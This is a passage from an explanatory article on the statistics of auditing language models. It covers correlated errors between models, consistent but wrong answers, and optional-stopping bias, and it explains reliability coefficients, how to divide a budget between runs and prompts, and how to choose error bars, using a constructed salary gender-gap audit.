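The first two copies improved by almost the same amount overall, but training on the logarithmic score made one less noisy, while training on the Brier score made the other better informed. Repeated runs should therefore help the better-informed copy more, and taking the median of five forecasts did lower its score by 0.0038, compared with 0.0026 for the less noisy copy. When the researchers repeated both kinds of training three times, the ranking by average Brier score reversed, but the difference in information and noise remained.

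Noise here includes more than run-to-run variation. If a model always gives 60% for one event and 40% for an equally likely one, that difference counts as noise, but rerunning the questions would not remove it. The three parts are estimates from a statistical model of the forecasts, and their total differs from the observed improvement by one to two percentage points.

### A second model is not an independent check

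Asking a different company's model may not avoid errors that one model repeats. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now outdated, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. It was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

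If three models have equally variable errors with a correlation of 0.77, their average has the same error variance as the average of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models. But this calculation overstates how redundant the models are, because their errors are all measured against the same outcome. Two perfect forecasters would both give 70% for an event, be off by 30 points if it happened, and have perfectly correlated errors.

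Forecasts from Metaculus users allow a rough correction for error that nobody could have avoided. The users' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.084, while the models' scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. If 0.084 represents the unavoidable error, and the models' departures from the users' forecast are unrelated to the users' errors, those departures have a correlation of about 0.5 between models. Three models would then provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

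All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is stronger evidence of shared error. Averaging their forecasts still leaves an overestimate of 11 points, so agreement among the three would have been little reason to trust them.

### Consistent wrong answers

Agreement between runs of one model is also weak evidence that its answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for a course. The students asked each question 50 times at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and from a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

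The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs on 77% of the science questions. Of these highly consistent answers, 48% were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, but when it reached 80% agreement on the same comparison, it was wrong 36% of the time. When the smaller model wrote out its reasoning, the error rate was lower, at 28%.

Questions with more agreement between runs were still more likely to have a correct majority answer in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The relation was weakest for GPT-4.1 on the science questions, where agreement was highest. If a model answers almost every question consistently, agreement can't be used to tell which answers are correct.

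Some of that agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy dropped from 50% to 29%, and the model kept the same majority answer across orders on only 35% of the questions. An auditor who kept the options in the same order on every run would have mistaken this position effect for confidence.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which come from different companies, were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option. Given how often each model chose each letter, chance would produce about five matches. The test was small, and Ding notes that the answer key may be wrong for a few of the questions.

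The students also wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), a later reanalysis, adds that the files do not show whether other sampling settings differed. Ding reran 48 of the science questions with a recorded model version and again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate.

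### Forecasting what finance chiefs will answer

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) found a gap between consistency and accuracy in judgements on a scale, similar to the one found with multiple-choice questions. The researchers had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer (CFO) of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The prompt included the CFO's earlier answers where these existed. They compared the ratings with 6,075 answers that real CFOs had given in a survey between 2002 and 2025.

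The researchers ran every prompt three times. About 96% of the variance was between survey responses and 4% between runs of the same prompt. The standard deviation across the three runs averaged 2.2 points. The usual formula for combining repeats gives an average of three runs a reliability of 0.985, so further runs would hardly change the results.

The averaged ratings nevertheless explained only 27% of the variance in the real answers and were 3.6 points too low on average. From the published figures, the mean squared error is about 289, which breaks down roughly as follows:

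- **Remaining run noise:** 4
- **Overall bias:** 13
- **Errors specific to each response:** 273

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) With unlimited runs, the typical error would fall from 17.0 points to 16.9. Rating every CFO at 60, the average of the real answers, would have given a typical error of 17.6. The model's ratings contain information about who is more optimistic, but as estimates of a person's answer they are barely better than a constant. Part of the error probably comes from the CFOs themselves, who might have answered differently on another day.

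The 96% also depends on how much the CFOs differ, so a high share can come from varied cases as well as from a steady model. It implies a run-to-run variance of about 11 and a variance between responses of about 260. For CFOs answering the survey for the first time, the prompt contained no earlier answers, and the model's ratings within a quarter had a standard deviation of only about 4 points. If the run-to-run variance was the same for them, differences between responses would account for around 60% of the total variance.

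All three runs used the same wording and came from one period of data collection, so their agreement doesn't show how rephrasing or later model updates would affect the results. Graham and colleagues point out that the name "gpt-5.4" can refer to different versions over time. They repeated the exercise with Gemma 4, an open-weight model with fixed weights, and its answers explained 26% of the variance in the real answers. This supports the overall relationship, but the two models may still have rated individual CFOs differently.

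### Five essays or five hundred

The number of cases an auditor needs to detect a bias depends on the size of the bias relative to the spread of the errors. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open-weight models mark essays from three data sets and compared the results with human markers' scores. They looked for the smallest number of essays at which a 95% bootstrap interval for the average error excluded zero.

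On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, five essays were typically enough. The models marked these essays far too harshly, especially for grammar. ASAP 2.0 is a set of school essays with one overall score from 1 to 6. With the full marking guidelines in the prompt, the best model on this set, Llama 3.1 70B, needed 515 essays in one part of the data and 1,460 in the other. With a short prompt, it needed only 20 in either part.

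An interval for the average error excludes zero when the average is more than about two standard errors from zero. The number of essays at which this happens is therefore roughly:

n = (1.96 × s / bias)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the errors across essays. Halving the bias quadruples the number of essays. The paper doesn't report s, but it does report the quadratic weighted kappa (κ), a measure of agreement that compares the mean squared error with what unrelated scores would produce:

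mean squared error = (1 − κ) × (variance of model scores + variance of human scores + bias²)

For ASAP with the full guidelines, this gives 0.399 × (0.91² + 1.01² + 0.05²) = 0.738. Subtracting the squared bias leaves a variance of 0.736, so s is about 0.86.

| Task for Llama 3.1 70B | Bias | s | Essays by the formula | Essays in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE grammar, short prompt | −1.04 | 0.63 | 2 | 5, the smallest number tried |
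| ASAP, short prompt | −0.39 | 0.80 | 16 | 20 in both parts |
| ASAP, full guidelines | −0.05 | 0.86 | 1,130 | 515 and 1,460 |

The spread is nearly the same for the two ASAP prompts, so the size of the bias explains almost all of the difference. The models ran at temperature 0 and gave one score per essay, so s measures how the error varies from essay to essay. Rerunning the same essays would not reduce s.

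The split between bias and spread also determines whether correcting a model's scores is worthwhile. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating a model's average error on a small set of marked essays and subtracting it from later scores. This would remove 73% of the mean squared error for grammar, but less than 1% for ASAP with the full guidelines, because the remaining disagreement there goes in both directions.

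Five essays are enough to detect the harsh marking of grammar but not to correct it accurately. With a spread of 0.63, the 95% interval extends about 0.8 points on either side of the estimated bias. Narrowing that to 0.1 points would take about 150 essays.

### Adding data until the interval excludes zero

Kucia and colleagues arrived at these counts by starting with five essays, adding five at a time and stopping at the first interval that excluded zero. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of wrongly excluding zero if the auditor checks once. Checking after every batch and stopping at the first exclusion raises that chance above 5%.

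The chance of a false finding is 14% after five looks at the data, 19% after ten and about 37% after 100, if errors are normally distributed with a known standard deviation and each look adds the same amount of data. It approaches 100% as the number of looks grows. An auditor who adds five essays at a time will have looked 103 times by 515 essays and 292 times by 1,460.

The first look, at five essays, is also unreliable. If all five errors have the same sign, so does the average of every bootstrap sample, and the interval excludes zero. For a model with no bias, whose errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 6% of the time. Other sets of five errors can also produce an interval that excludes zero, which brings the false-alarm rate to roughly 15% for normally distributed errors.

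Even so, the bias on ASAP is probably real. The average error over all 24,728 essays is −0.05, about nine standard errors from zero. The bias on ELLIPSE grammar is also too large to plausibly be a false alarm. The stopping rule mainly makes the counts unreliable. The first crossing depends on the order of the essays, which helps explain why the same model and prompt needed 515 essays in one part of the data and 1,460 in the other.

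Stopping at that point also exaggerates the bias. With 515 essays and a spread of 0.86, the interval excludes zero only if the average error is at least 0.07 points, but the average error over the whole data set is 0.05. An auditor who stopped there and subtracted the estimate from later scores would overcorrect.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of essays or runs before looking at the results. An auditor who wants to check results along the way can use *anytime-valid* intervals, which keep the chance of wrongly excluding the true value below 5% no matter how often the auditor looks. *CITE* (2026) applies this kind of inference to repeated answers from a language model. These intervals are, however, wider than an ordinary interval from the same amount of data.

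## Choosing the number of runs: a protocol that withdrew its fixed counts

In the first version of the Dice Roll Method, a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, Żatuchin advised 5 runs per prompt for exploratory work, 10 for confirming a finding and 15 for a rigorous audit. Żatuchin withdrew all three numbers in the second version because the reliability values behind them matched the output of a synthetic data generator. The original analysis notebook had replaced the collected answers with artificial data. The second version is based on a new analysis from October 2026.

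In the same correction, Żatuchin also withdrew gender differences reported for two models and changed the stated collection period of one data set from about two weeks to 36 minutes, which is too short to reveal much drift. Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, a company that sells a product based on the method, and all the brand data come from Żatuchin's own earlier studies. The formula behind the corrected figures carries over directly to salaries and probabilities, but the figures themselves don't, because they are based on counts of the brands that each answer mentions.

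### The reliability coefficient

The protocol's *reliability coefficient*, written G, is:

G = cell variance / (cell variance + residual variance / n)

A *cell* is one prompt sent to one model, and n is the number of runs per cell. The cell variance describes how much the cells' true averages differ, and the residual variance describes how much runs differ within a cell. G is the share of the variance in the measured averages that comes from real differences between cells. If an auditor repeated the whole audit, the old and new averages would have a correlation of about G. With one run per cell, G equals the intraclass correlation.

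A common target is G = 0.80. Putting 0.80 into the formula and solving for n gives the number of runs:

- cell variance = 0.80 × (cell variance + residual variance / n)
- 0.20 × cell variance = 0.80 × residual variance / n
- n = 4 × residual variance / cell variance

For a target of 0.90, the 4 becomes a 9.

Żatuchin applied the formula to two sets of real answers, with very different results:

| Cells compared | G at five runs | 95% interval | Runs for G = 0.80 |
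|---|---|---|---|
| 250 different questions, three models | 0.96 | 0.96 to 0.97 | 1 |
| Five versions of one question, Gemini only | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.52 | About 54, very uncertain |

For the 250 questions, the cell variance was 0.414 and the residual variance 0.080, measured on the logarithms of the counts. The rule gives 4 × 0.080 / 0.414 = 0.77, so a single run is enough. For the five versions of one question, which asked for Valentine's Day gifts for a husband, boyfriend, wife, girlfriend or partner, G was 0.27 at five runs. That implies about 54 runs to reach 0.80, but the interval runs from about 19 to infinitely many. Żatuchin concludes that these data cannot determine the number of runs needed.

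Gemini's gift answers were about as noisy as the answers to the 250 questions. They mentioned 11.8 brands on average with a variance of 11.9, or roughly 0.09 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.080 for the 250 questions. G was low because the five versions produced nearly the same average number of brands, which left little real variation to measure. Matched prompts in a bias audit are also versions of one question, so they are likely to resemble the gift prompts more than the 250 questions.

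Żatuchin tested the formula on three data sets from independent teams, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Variances estimated from the first ten runs predicted the reliability of averages to within 0.05 in 37 of 39 tests. The fixed run counts failed the same check. In one data set, 24 models took political orientation tests. Five runs gave a G of at least 0.80 for 22 of them, but only about 0.07 for qwen-14b-chat, which would need roughly 270 runs to reach 0.80.

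How high G is depends on what the auditor treats as error. In Kishore's simulated ratings, agreement between runs of the same prompt and model was .93, but reliability was only .74 once variation across wordings and models counted as error.

A high G also doesn't show that the numbers are correct. Żatuchin's first count of the 250 questions found the consulting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, because the software searched for the letters "ey" even inside words such as "they". The corrected count was 437. Kishore built a similar fault into the simulated ratings by making the models reward longer texts. Neither the reliability analysis nor the usual measures of agreement with human raters detected it.

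### Reliable averages, undetected disparities

An audit can measure differences between questions very reliably and still have little chance of detecting a disparity. Suppose an auditor asks for salaries in many jobs. The true averages for the jobs have a standard deviation of $30,000, and the run-to-run standard deviation is $5,000. One run per job gives a G of 0.97, and five runs give 0.99. But the differences between jobs don't help the auditor compare Laura and Daniel Bennett, who are applying for the same job. With five runs each, the standard error of the gap between them is $3,162. Detecting a true gap of $3,000 with 80% probability would take about 45 runs per applicant.

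Żatuchin's simulations show the same problem with brand counts. They compare two versions of one prompt, the two arms, on one model. The difference is measured by *Cliff's δ*, the probability that a random answer from one arm is higher than a random answer from the other, minus the probability that it is lower. By convention, a δ of 0.474 or more is large. Without ties, a δ of 0.474 means that the answer from the higher arm is the larger one in about 74% of comparisons. With five runs per arm, an audit detected an effect of this size only 15 to 19% of the time, depending on the assumed distribution of the counts.

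With ten runs per arm, the figure was 43 to 63%. Reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs for the large effect, at least 30 for a medium one and more than 40 for a small one. An auditor may therefore need dozens of runs to compare two arms, even when one run is enough for a reliable average.

Adding prompts also raises the power. In another simulation, Żatuchin combined eight prompts and three models in one test, which detected a small effect 64% of the time with five runs of each combination. An audit of one prompt can achieve at most this power, and that figure depends on the effect being similar across prompts.

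Extra runs could not have settled the one gender comparison that remained after the correction. Gemini mentioned an average of 11.3 brands for male recipients and 12.9 for female ones. Each average came from 20 answers, but those answers came from only two prompts. There are six ways to label two of the four prompts male and the other two female, so a test that shuffles these labels cannot give a two-sided p-value below 1/3, however many times the auditor runs each prompt.

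### How much repetition can achieve

In a study of code evaluation first posted in June 2026, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the limit on what repetition can achieve. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. An online judge marked each of the 15,840 programs as right or wrong. The variance of a model's average score is:

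variance = (problem variance + run variance / R) / N

N is the number of problems and R the number of runs per problem. The problem variance describes how much a model's true success rate differs between problems. Unlimited runs remove the run variance but leave the problem variance, so the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of a single-run score is:

ceiling = 1 + run variance / problem variance

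For Gemini 3 Flash, the run variance was 0.0636 and the problem variance 0.0900, which gives a ceiling of 1.71, the highest among the 14 models with comparable settings. The median ceiling was 1.34 and the lowest was 1.05, for Qwen-Turbo. Because the width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. Doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29%.

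The ceilings are low because the models rarely gave mixed results on a problem. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it, and caution that the ceilings may be higher at other temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty. The ceilings apply only to claims about new problems, not to claims about these 99 alone.

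Comparisons between arms can have much higher ceilings, because matching cancels the differences between problems. The matched-prompt formula from the salary audits gives a ceiling of 1 + 2σ²/τ², where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and τ is the standard deviation of the true difference across pairs. In the earlier example, where σ is $5,000 and τ is $2,000, the ceiling is 13.5.

Wang found evidence for this in comparisons of two models on the same questions, where run noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On the MATH500 mathematics test, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the runs, which implies a ceiling above 5. Wang compared models rather than versions of a prompt, but the cancellation works the same way.

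### Dividing a budget between runs and prompt pairs

Adding pairs of matched prompts also reduces run noise, so a high ceiling doesn't mean that repetition is the best way to spend money. Repetition is worthwhile only when a new pair requires more than its runs, for instance when someone has to write and check a realistic case.

Suppose each new pair costs c_pair to prepare and each run costs c_run. An audit with P pairs and R runs per arm then costs P × (c_pair + 2R × c_run), and the variance of its estimated disparity is (τ² + 2σ²/R) / P. Multiplying the two removes P:

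cost × variance = (c_pair + 2R × c_run) × (τ² + 2σ²/R)

Two parts of this product depend on R. One, 2R × c_run × τ², grows with the number of runs, and the other, 2σ² × c_pair / R, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the budget rule:

best R = √( (σ²/τ²) × (c_pair / c_run) )

Zhou and colleagues give the equivalent rule for single prompts. Matched prompts double both the run variance and the number of runs, so the factors of 2 cancel.

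Take an audit of salaries in thousands of dollars, with σ = 2, τ² = 3.1 and a new pair that costs as much as 20 runs. The best number of runs per arm is √(4/3.1 × 20) = √25.8, or about five. The table shows what a budget worth 3,000 runs would achieve:

| Runs per arm | Pairs | Standard error of the disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | $286 |
| 2 | 125 | $238 |
| 5 | 100 | $217 |
| 10 | 75 | $228 |
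| 20 | 50 | $265 |
| 50 | 25 | $361 |

Any number of runs from two to ten comes within 10% of the best result, so an auditor needs only a rough idea of σ, τ and the costs. Fifty runs per arm would be a serious mistake, because the budget would then cover only 25 pairs.

If software creates new pairs by inserting names from a long list, the pairs cost almost nothing to prepare, and the best number of runs per pair is one. *Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment* (Mathiassen and Bolin, 2011) reached a similar conclusion about measuring people's exposure to hazards at work. It compared 225 combinations of costs and variances, and in many of them the best plan was to measure as many people as possible once each. The main exceptions were when recruiting people was expensive and they differed little from one another.

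*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested such a division of the budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with a known answer key. A pilot of 30 questions showed that differences between questions caused most of the variance, so the plan spent money on new questions first and added other wordings only after all 200 available questions had been used. Asking each question three times with the same wording produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same money. Asking each question once worked well until the questions ran out, after which a single wording could not reduce the error further.

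The best division can differ considerably for another task. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, the choice of judge model was the largest source of variance. Using three judges and three wordings, without repeats, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the original design. A design with five wordings and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%.

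The budget rule gives every pair the same number of runs, which is simple but not always most efficient. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, developed a more elaborate method for dividing a budget between tasks and repeats. With 1,100 answers per model configuration on a programming test, their method gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, and the median reduction in width was 31%.

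### Estimating the spreads in a pilot

The budget rule needs values for σ and τ, which an auditor can estimate in a small pilot. The pilot needs at least two runs per arm, because with only one the auditor cannot separate run noise from real differences between pairs. Zhou and colleagues consider being able to separate the two the main reason to repeat runs on their programming problems, more important than the gain in precision.

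Suppose the pilot has 12 pairs with three runs per arm, or 72 runs in total. The calculation, again in thousands of dollars, is:

1. Calculate the variance of the three answers in each of the 24 arms and average the results. If the average is 4.0, σ is 2.
2. Subtract one arm's mean from the other's in each pair, and calculate the variance of the 12 differences. Suppose it is 5.77.
3. Work out how much of that variance is run noise: 2σ²/R = 2 × 4.0 / 3 = 2.67.
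4. Subtract the run noise to get τ² = 5.77 − 2.67 = 3.10.

The pilot estimates σ fairly well because all 24 arms contribute. If the answers are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from about 1.7 to 2.5. The estimate of τ² is much less precise because it depends on only 12 differences. Even if σ were known exactly, the interval for τ² would run from about 0.2 to 14.

This uncertainty can change the choice of R considerably, but the effect on the standard error is modest. With a cost ratio of 20, the two ends of the interval for τ² give about 19 and two runs per arm. If the example's values are correct, choosing 19 would increase the standard error by about 20% and choosing two would increase it by 10%. The number of pairs is harder to plan. To reach a standard error of $217 with five runs per arm, the audit would need 39 pairs at one end of the interval and 331 at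 the other.

A better estimate of τ² requires more pairs; more runs of the same 12 would hardly improve it. If the subtraction in the last step gives a negative number, an auditor has to treat τ² as zero for the calculation, but 12 pairs are too few to show that the disparity is the same for every pair.

Twelve is also a common rule of thumb for the number of participants per group in a pilot study. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains that the rule is based on how precisely the pilot estimates a variance, and that such a pilot is not meant to detect an effect. For medical trials, Teare, Dimairo and colleagues (2014), in *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, recommend measuring at least 70 people in the pilot, 35 per group. They simulated 10,000 pilots of each size and found that small ones tend to underestimate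 the standard deviation, which makes the main study too small. For τ, the equivalent of a person is a pair of prompts, so 70 runs of one pair would not meet their recommendation.

The same problem arises in pilots that include several wordings or models, which usually have fewer wordings or models than runs. In Kishore's simulation with three models, the estimated variance between models' average scores was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings that experts have checked for equivalence. Only a few suitable models may be available, so an auditor may have to limit the conclusions to the models tested.

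The pairs in a pilot must also be as varied as those in the main audit. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew 100 mathematics problems from different numbers of templates, each of which produces many versions of one problem. The standard deviation of a model's average score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. Twelve salary pairs that differ only in the employer's name could similarly give a τ much too low for an audit covering many jobs.

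Qiu also tested how well pilots of different sizes predict this loss of precision. With six source questions, the predictions ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high, leaving out the most extreme 5% at each end. With 15 to 24 questions, the range was about 12% too low to 16% too high. But the standard pilot of 15 questions took 2,560 model calls, while the evaluation it was meant to plan took only 1,600. Qiu concludes that such a pilot is worthwhile only if its results serve several evaluations.

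An auditor can include the pilot's answers in the main audit, so that fewer new answers are needed. The auditor should then choose the audit's size using only σ and τ, because also looking at the disparity may tempt them to stop when the result is favourable. Earlier audits can replace a pilot. On a set of software engineering tasks, Qiu used public results from three earlier AI systems to predict the loss of precision for a typical new system, with a median error of 1%. Individual systems varied considerably, so an auditor who plans from an older model's σ and τ should recalculate both once the new model's answers are in.

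## One small audit analysed several ways: choosing and reporting error bars

Whether a small audit finds a disparity can depend on how the auditor calculates the error bars. In a constructed data set, an auditor asks a model what starting salary Laura Bennett and Daniel Bennett should request in 12 different jobs. That makes 12 pairs of matched prompts, and the auditor runs every prompt five times, for 120 answers in total. Answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of $2,000, and the average answers for different jobs have a standard deviation of $10,000. Subtracting Laura's average from Daniel's gives one difference per job, in thousands of dollars:

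3, −1, 4, 0.5, 2.5, −2, 5, 1, −0.5, 3.5, 0, 2

The mean is 1.5, so the model suggests $1,500 more for Daniel on average.

### Three intervals from 120 answers

The table shows three ways to calculate a 95% confidence interval for this gap, in thousands of dollars.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval | Correct for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unmatched groups of 60 answers | √(2 × (10² + 2²) / 60) = 1.86 | −2.2 to 5.2 | 60 jobs for Laura and 60 other jobs for Daniel, each run once |
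| Run noise only | √(2 × 2² / 60) = 0.37 | 0.8 to 2.2 | The average gap in these 12 jobs |
| The 12 differences as the sample | 2.17 / √12 = 0.63 | 0.1 to 2.9 | The average gap in all jobs of this kind |

Treating the answers as two unmatched groups counts repeated runs as separate prompts, which makes the interval too narrow, and ignores the matching, which makes it too wide. These two mistakes roughly cancelled in the GPT-4 salary data, but here the second has the larger effect and the interval is much too wide. An auditor who used one average per job in each arm but still ignored the matching would get an interval from −7.0 to 10.0. Matching narrows the interval so much here because the correlation between Laura's and Daniel's averages is about 0.98.

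Wang gives a similar example from HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. If two typical models each solve about half the problems, an unmatched comparison has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Either matching the problems or averaging many runs reduces it to about 4, and doing both reduces it to 1 or 2.

The interval based on run noise is correct if the auditor cares only about these 12 jobs, perhaps because a careers website offers advice on exactly those. Wang compares this case to a driving theory test whose questions everyone knows in advance. The interval does not cover a thirteenth job, because it leaves out how much the gap varies between jobs. The 12 differences have a variance of 4.73, of which run noise accounts for 2 × 2² / 5 = 1.6. The remaining 3.13 implies that the true gaps have a standard deviation of about $1,770 across jobs. If these gaps follow a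 bell curve, the model would favour Laura in about one job in five.

The interval based on the 12 differences includes both sources of variation. Even with unlimited runs, it would extend from about 0.4 to 2.6. It assumes that the 12 jobs resemble a random sample from some larger set. That is reasonable if the auditor drew them at random from a list of occupations, but less so if the auditor picked jobs where a gender gap seemed likely.

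With a standard error of 0.63, the audit would detect a true gap of about $1,900 in 80% of attempts. If the true gap is $1,500, another audit of the same size would find a significant difference only slightly more than half the time.

### Pairs and clusters

Much of the recent advice on error bars for AI tests builds on *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic. The paper covers comparing two models on the same questions, but the arithmetic is the same for comparing two names in the same prompts. Miller's method uses one averaged difference per question, as the third row of the table does, so the standard error for the 12 jobs is also 0.63. But its 95% interval uses the multiplier 1.96, which gives a range of 0.3 to 2.7.

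Questions can also come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error about three times as large. On another reading test, RACE-H, it increased by only 10%. When each group contributes its differences from the overall mean, the formula for n pairs is:

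standard error = √(Σ (sum of the group's deviations)²) / n

Suppose that the 12 jobs come from four fields. The three lowest differences (−2, −1 and −0.5) are all in nursing, the next three in teaching, the next three in sales and the three highest in engineering. Added up by field, the deviations from the mean of 1.5 are −8, −3, 3 and 8, so the standard error is √(64 + 9 + 9 + 64) / 12, or about 1.0. Miller's interval widens and now runs from −0.5 to 3.5. But four fields are too few for the multiplier 1.96, and a t interval based on the four field averages runs from −2.2 to 5.2. The data can therefore support a claim about jobs within these four fields even if they don't support one about fields in general.

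Even very large tests can have this problem. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Allowing for similarity within subjects changed the conclusion about whether the test was large enough to tell some of these models apart.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get narrower error bars. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, it gets a question right if that chance was above one half and wrong otherwise. The run noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

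### Is 12 enough?

Bowyer and colleagues object to using Miller's approach on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, the usual intervals were too narrow even after correcting for clusters or pairing the questions, and the bootstrap was also unreliable. They set no minimum sample size because the number needed depends on the data.

Their simulations used answers marked right or wrong, so the results do not carry over directly to dollar amounts. Their criticism of the multiplier does apply. With 12 differences drawn from a normal distribution, an interval that uses a multiplier of 1.96 contains the true mean only about 92% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues note in an appendix that the t interval is exact for normally distributed data, whatever the sample size. The audit's 12 differences are symmetric around their mean and include no extreme values, so the t interval,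 from 0.1 to 2.9, is a sensible choice. Bootstrapping the differences gives an interval from about 0.3 to 2.7, which is too narrow for much the same reason as Miller's interval.

An auditor could also count how often Daniel got more and apply the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for right-or-wrong data. Daniel got more in eight of the 11 jobs with a difference, and the Wilson interval for that share runs from 43% to 90%. Because the interval includes 50%, the result is no longer statistically significant. Counting ignores the sizes of the differences, which here are larger in the jobs that favour Daniel than in those that favour Laura. The count can still help describe how widespread the disparity is.

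### Modelling every answer

Other statisticians prefer to fit a single model to all 120 answers. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for doing this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They call Miller's advice a starting point but object to averaging answers before analysis, because this can hide variation and lead to overconfident conclusions. Their framework is designed to work even with fewer than 20 data points per test.

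HiBayES is *hierarchical*: it treats the gaps in different jobs as related and uses data from all the jobs to estimate each one. With the values above, about 66% of the variance in the observed gaps is real variation between jobs (3.13 / 4.73), so the model moves each gap about a third of the way towards the mean. The largest gap shrinks from $5,000 to about $3,800, and the gap of $2,000 in Laura's favour shrinks to about $800. These estimates are usually better guides to individual jobs than the raw gaps, which include chance variation from the five runs in each arm.

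The objection to averaging matters little for the average gap in this audit, because every prompt has five runs and the scatter of the 12 differences already includes the run noise. Averaging becomes a problem when some prompts have five usable answers and others only two, because a simple analysis then gives precise and imprecise differences the same weight.

HiBayES is also *Bayesian*, which means the analyst first states how plausible different values are, in a distribution called the *prior*, and then updates it with the data. In a simplified version of the model that uses only the 12 differences, the choice of prior affects whether the 95% interval includes zero. With a very broad prior for the average gap, the interval is almost the same as the t interval, 0.1 to 2.9. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of $1,000, which makes gaps above $2,000 unlikely, the interval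 runs from about −0.2 to 2.1.

Advocates of Bayesian methods disagree about which prior to use. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the data alone determine the error bars. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a uniform prior is often hard to justify because analysts usually know something about the likely result, so they recommend mildly informative priors. In a bias audit, an informative prior is easier to attack, because a company under audit would benefit from one that favours small gaps. An auditor who uses one should choose it before collecting the data and also report the result under a broad prior.

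HiBayES includes a simple rule for comparing two models. They count as different if their 95% intervals do not overlap and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. A partial overlap is inconclusive. This rule works badly for matched prompts. Laura's and Daniel's average salaries each have an interval of about $6,400 on either side, because jobs differ so much in pay. The two intervals overlap by 88%, so the comparison is inconclusive under the rule, although the interval for the difference excludes zero. If Laura's interval extended $8,000 on either side, it would contain Daniel's, and the two arms would count as equivalent. An equivalence test avoids this problem by comparing the difference itself with a margin fixed in advance. With these 12 jobs, the two arms would pass the test at a margin of $3,000 but not at $2,000.

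### Fixed questions or a wider population

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's performance on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and its performance on all similar questions *generalized accuracy*. In the salary audit, these correspond to the gap in the 12 jobs (0.8 to 2.2) and the gap in jobs of this kind (0.1 to 2.9). If every difference had been $300 smaller, only the interval for the fixed 12 jobs would exclude zero. Using the wider interval for the fixed jobs would also be a mistake, because it would overstate the uncertainty.

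The report recommends *mixed models* for estimating generalized accuracy. These models fit all the answers at once and treat the questions as a random sample. Keller and colleagues applied them to 22 language models on three tests and got narrower intervals than with simpler methods. The trade-off, according to NIST's summary of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, is that mixed models need more assumptions about the data.

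The simplest mixed model for the 120 answers has an effect for the name, a random effect for the job and run noise. It gives a standard error of 0.40 and an interval from 0.7 to 2.3. That interval is too narrow for a claim about all similar jobs, because the model assumes that the gap between Daniel and Laura is the same in every job. The data are inconsistent with this assumption. If the 12 differences varied only because of run noise, their variance would be about 1.6, and a value as high as the observed 4.73 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. A model that lets the gap vary between jobs gives the same interval as the t method, 0.1 to 2.9.

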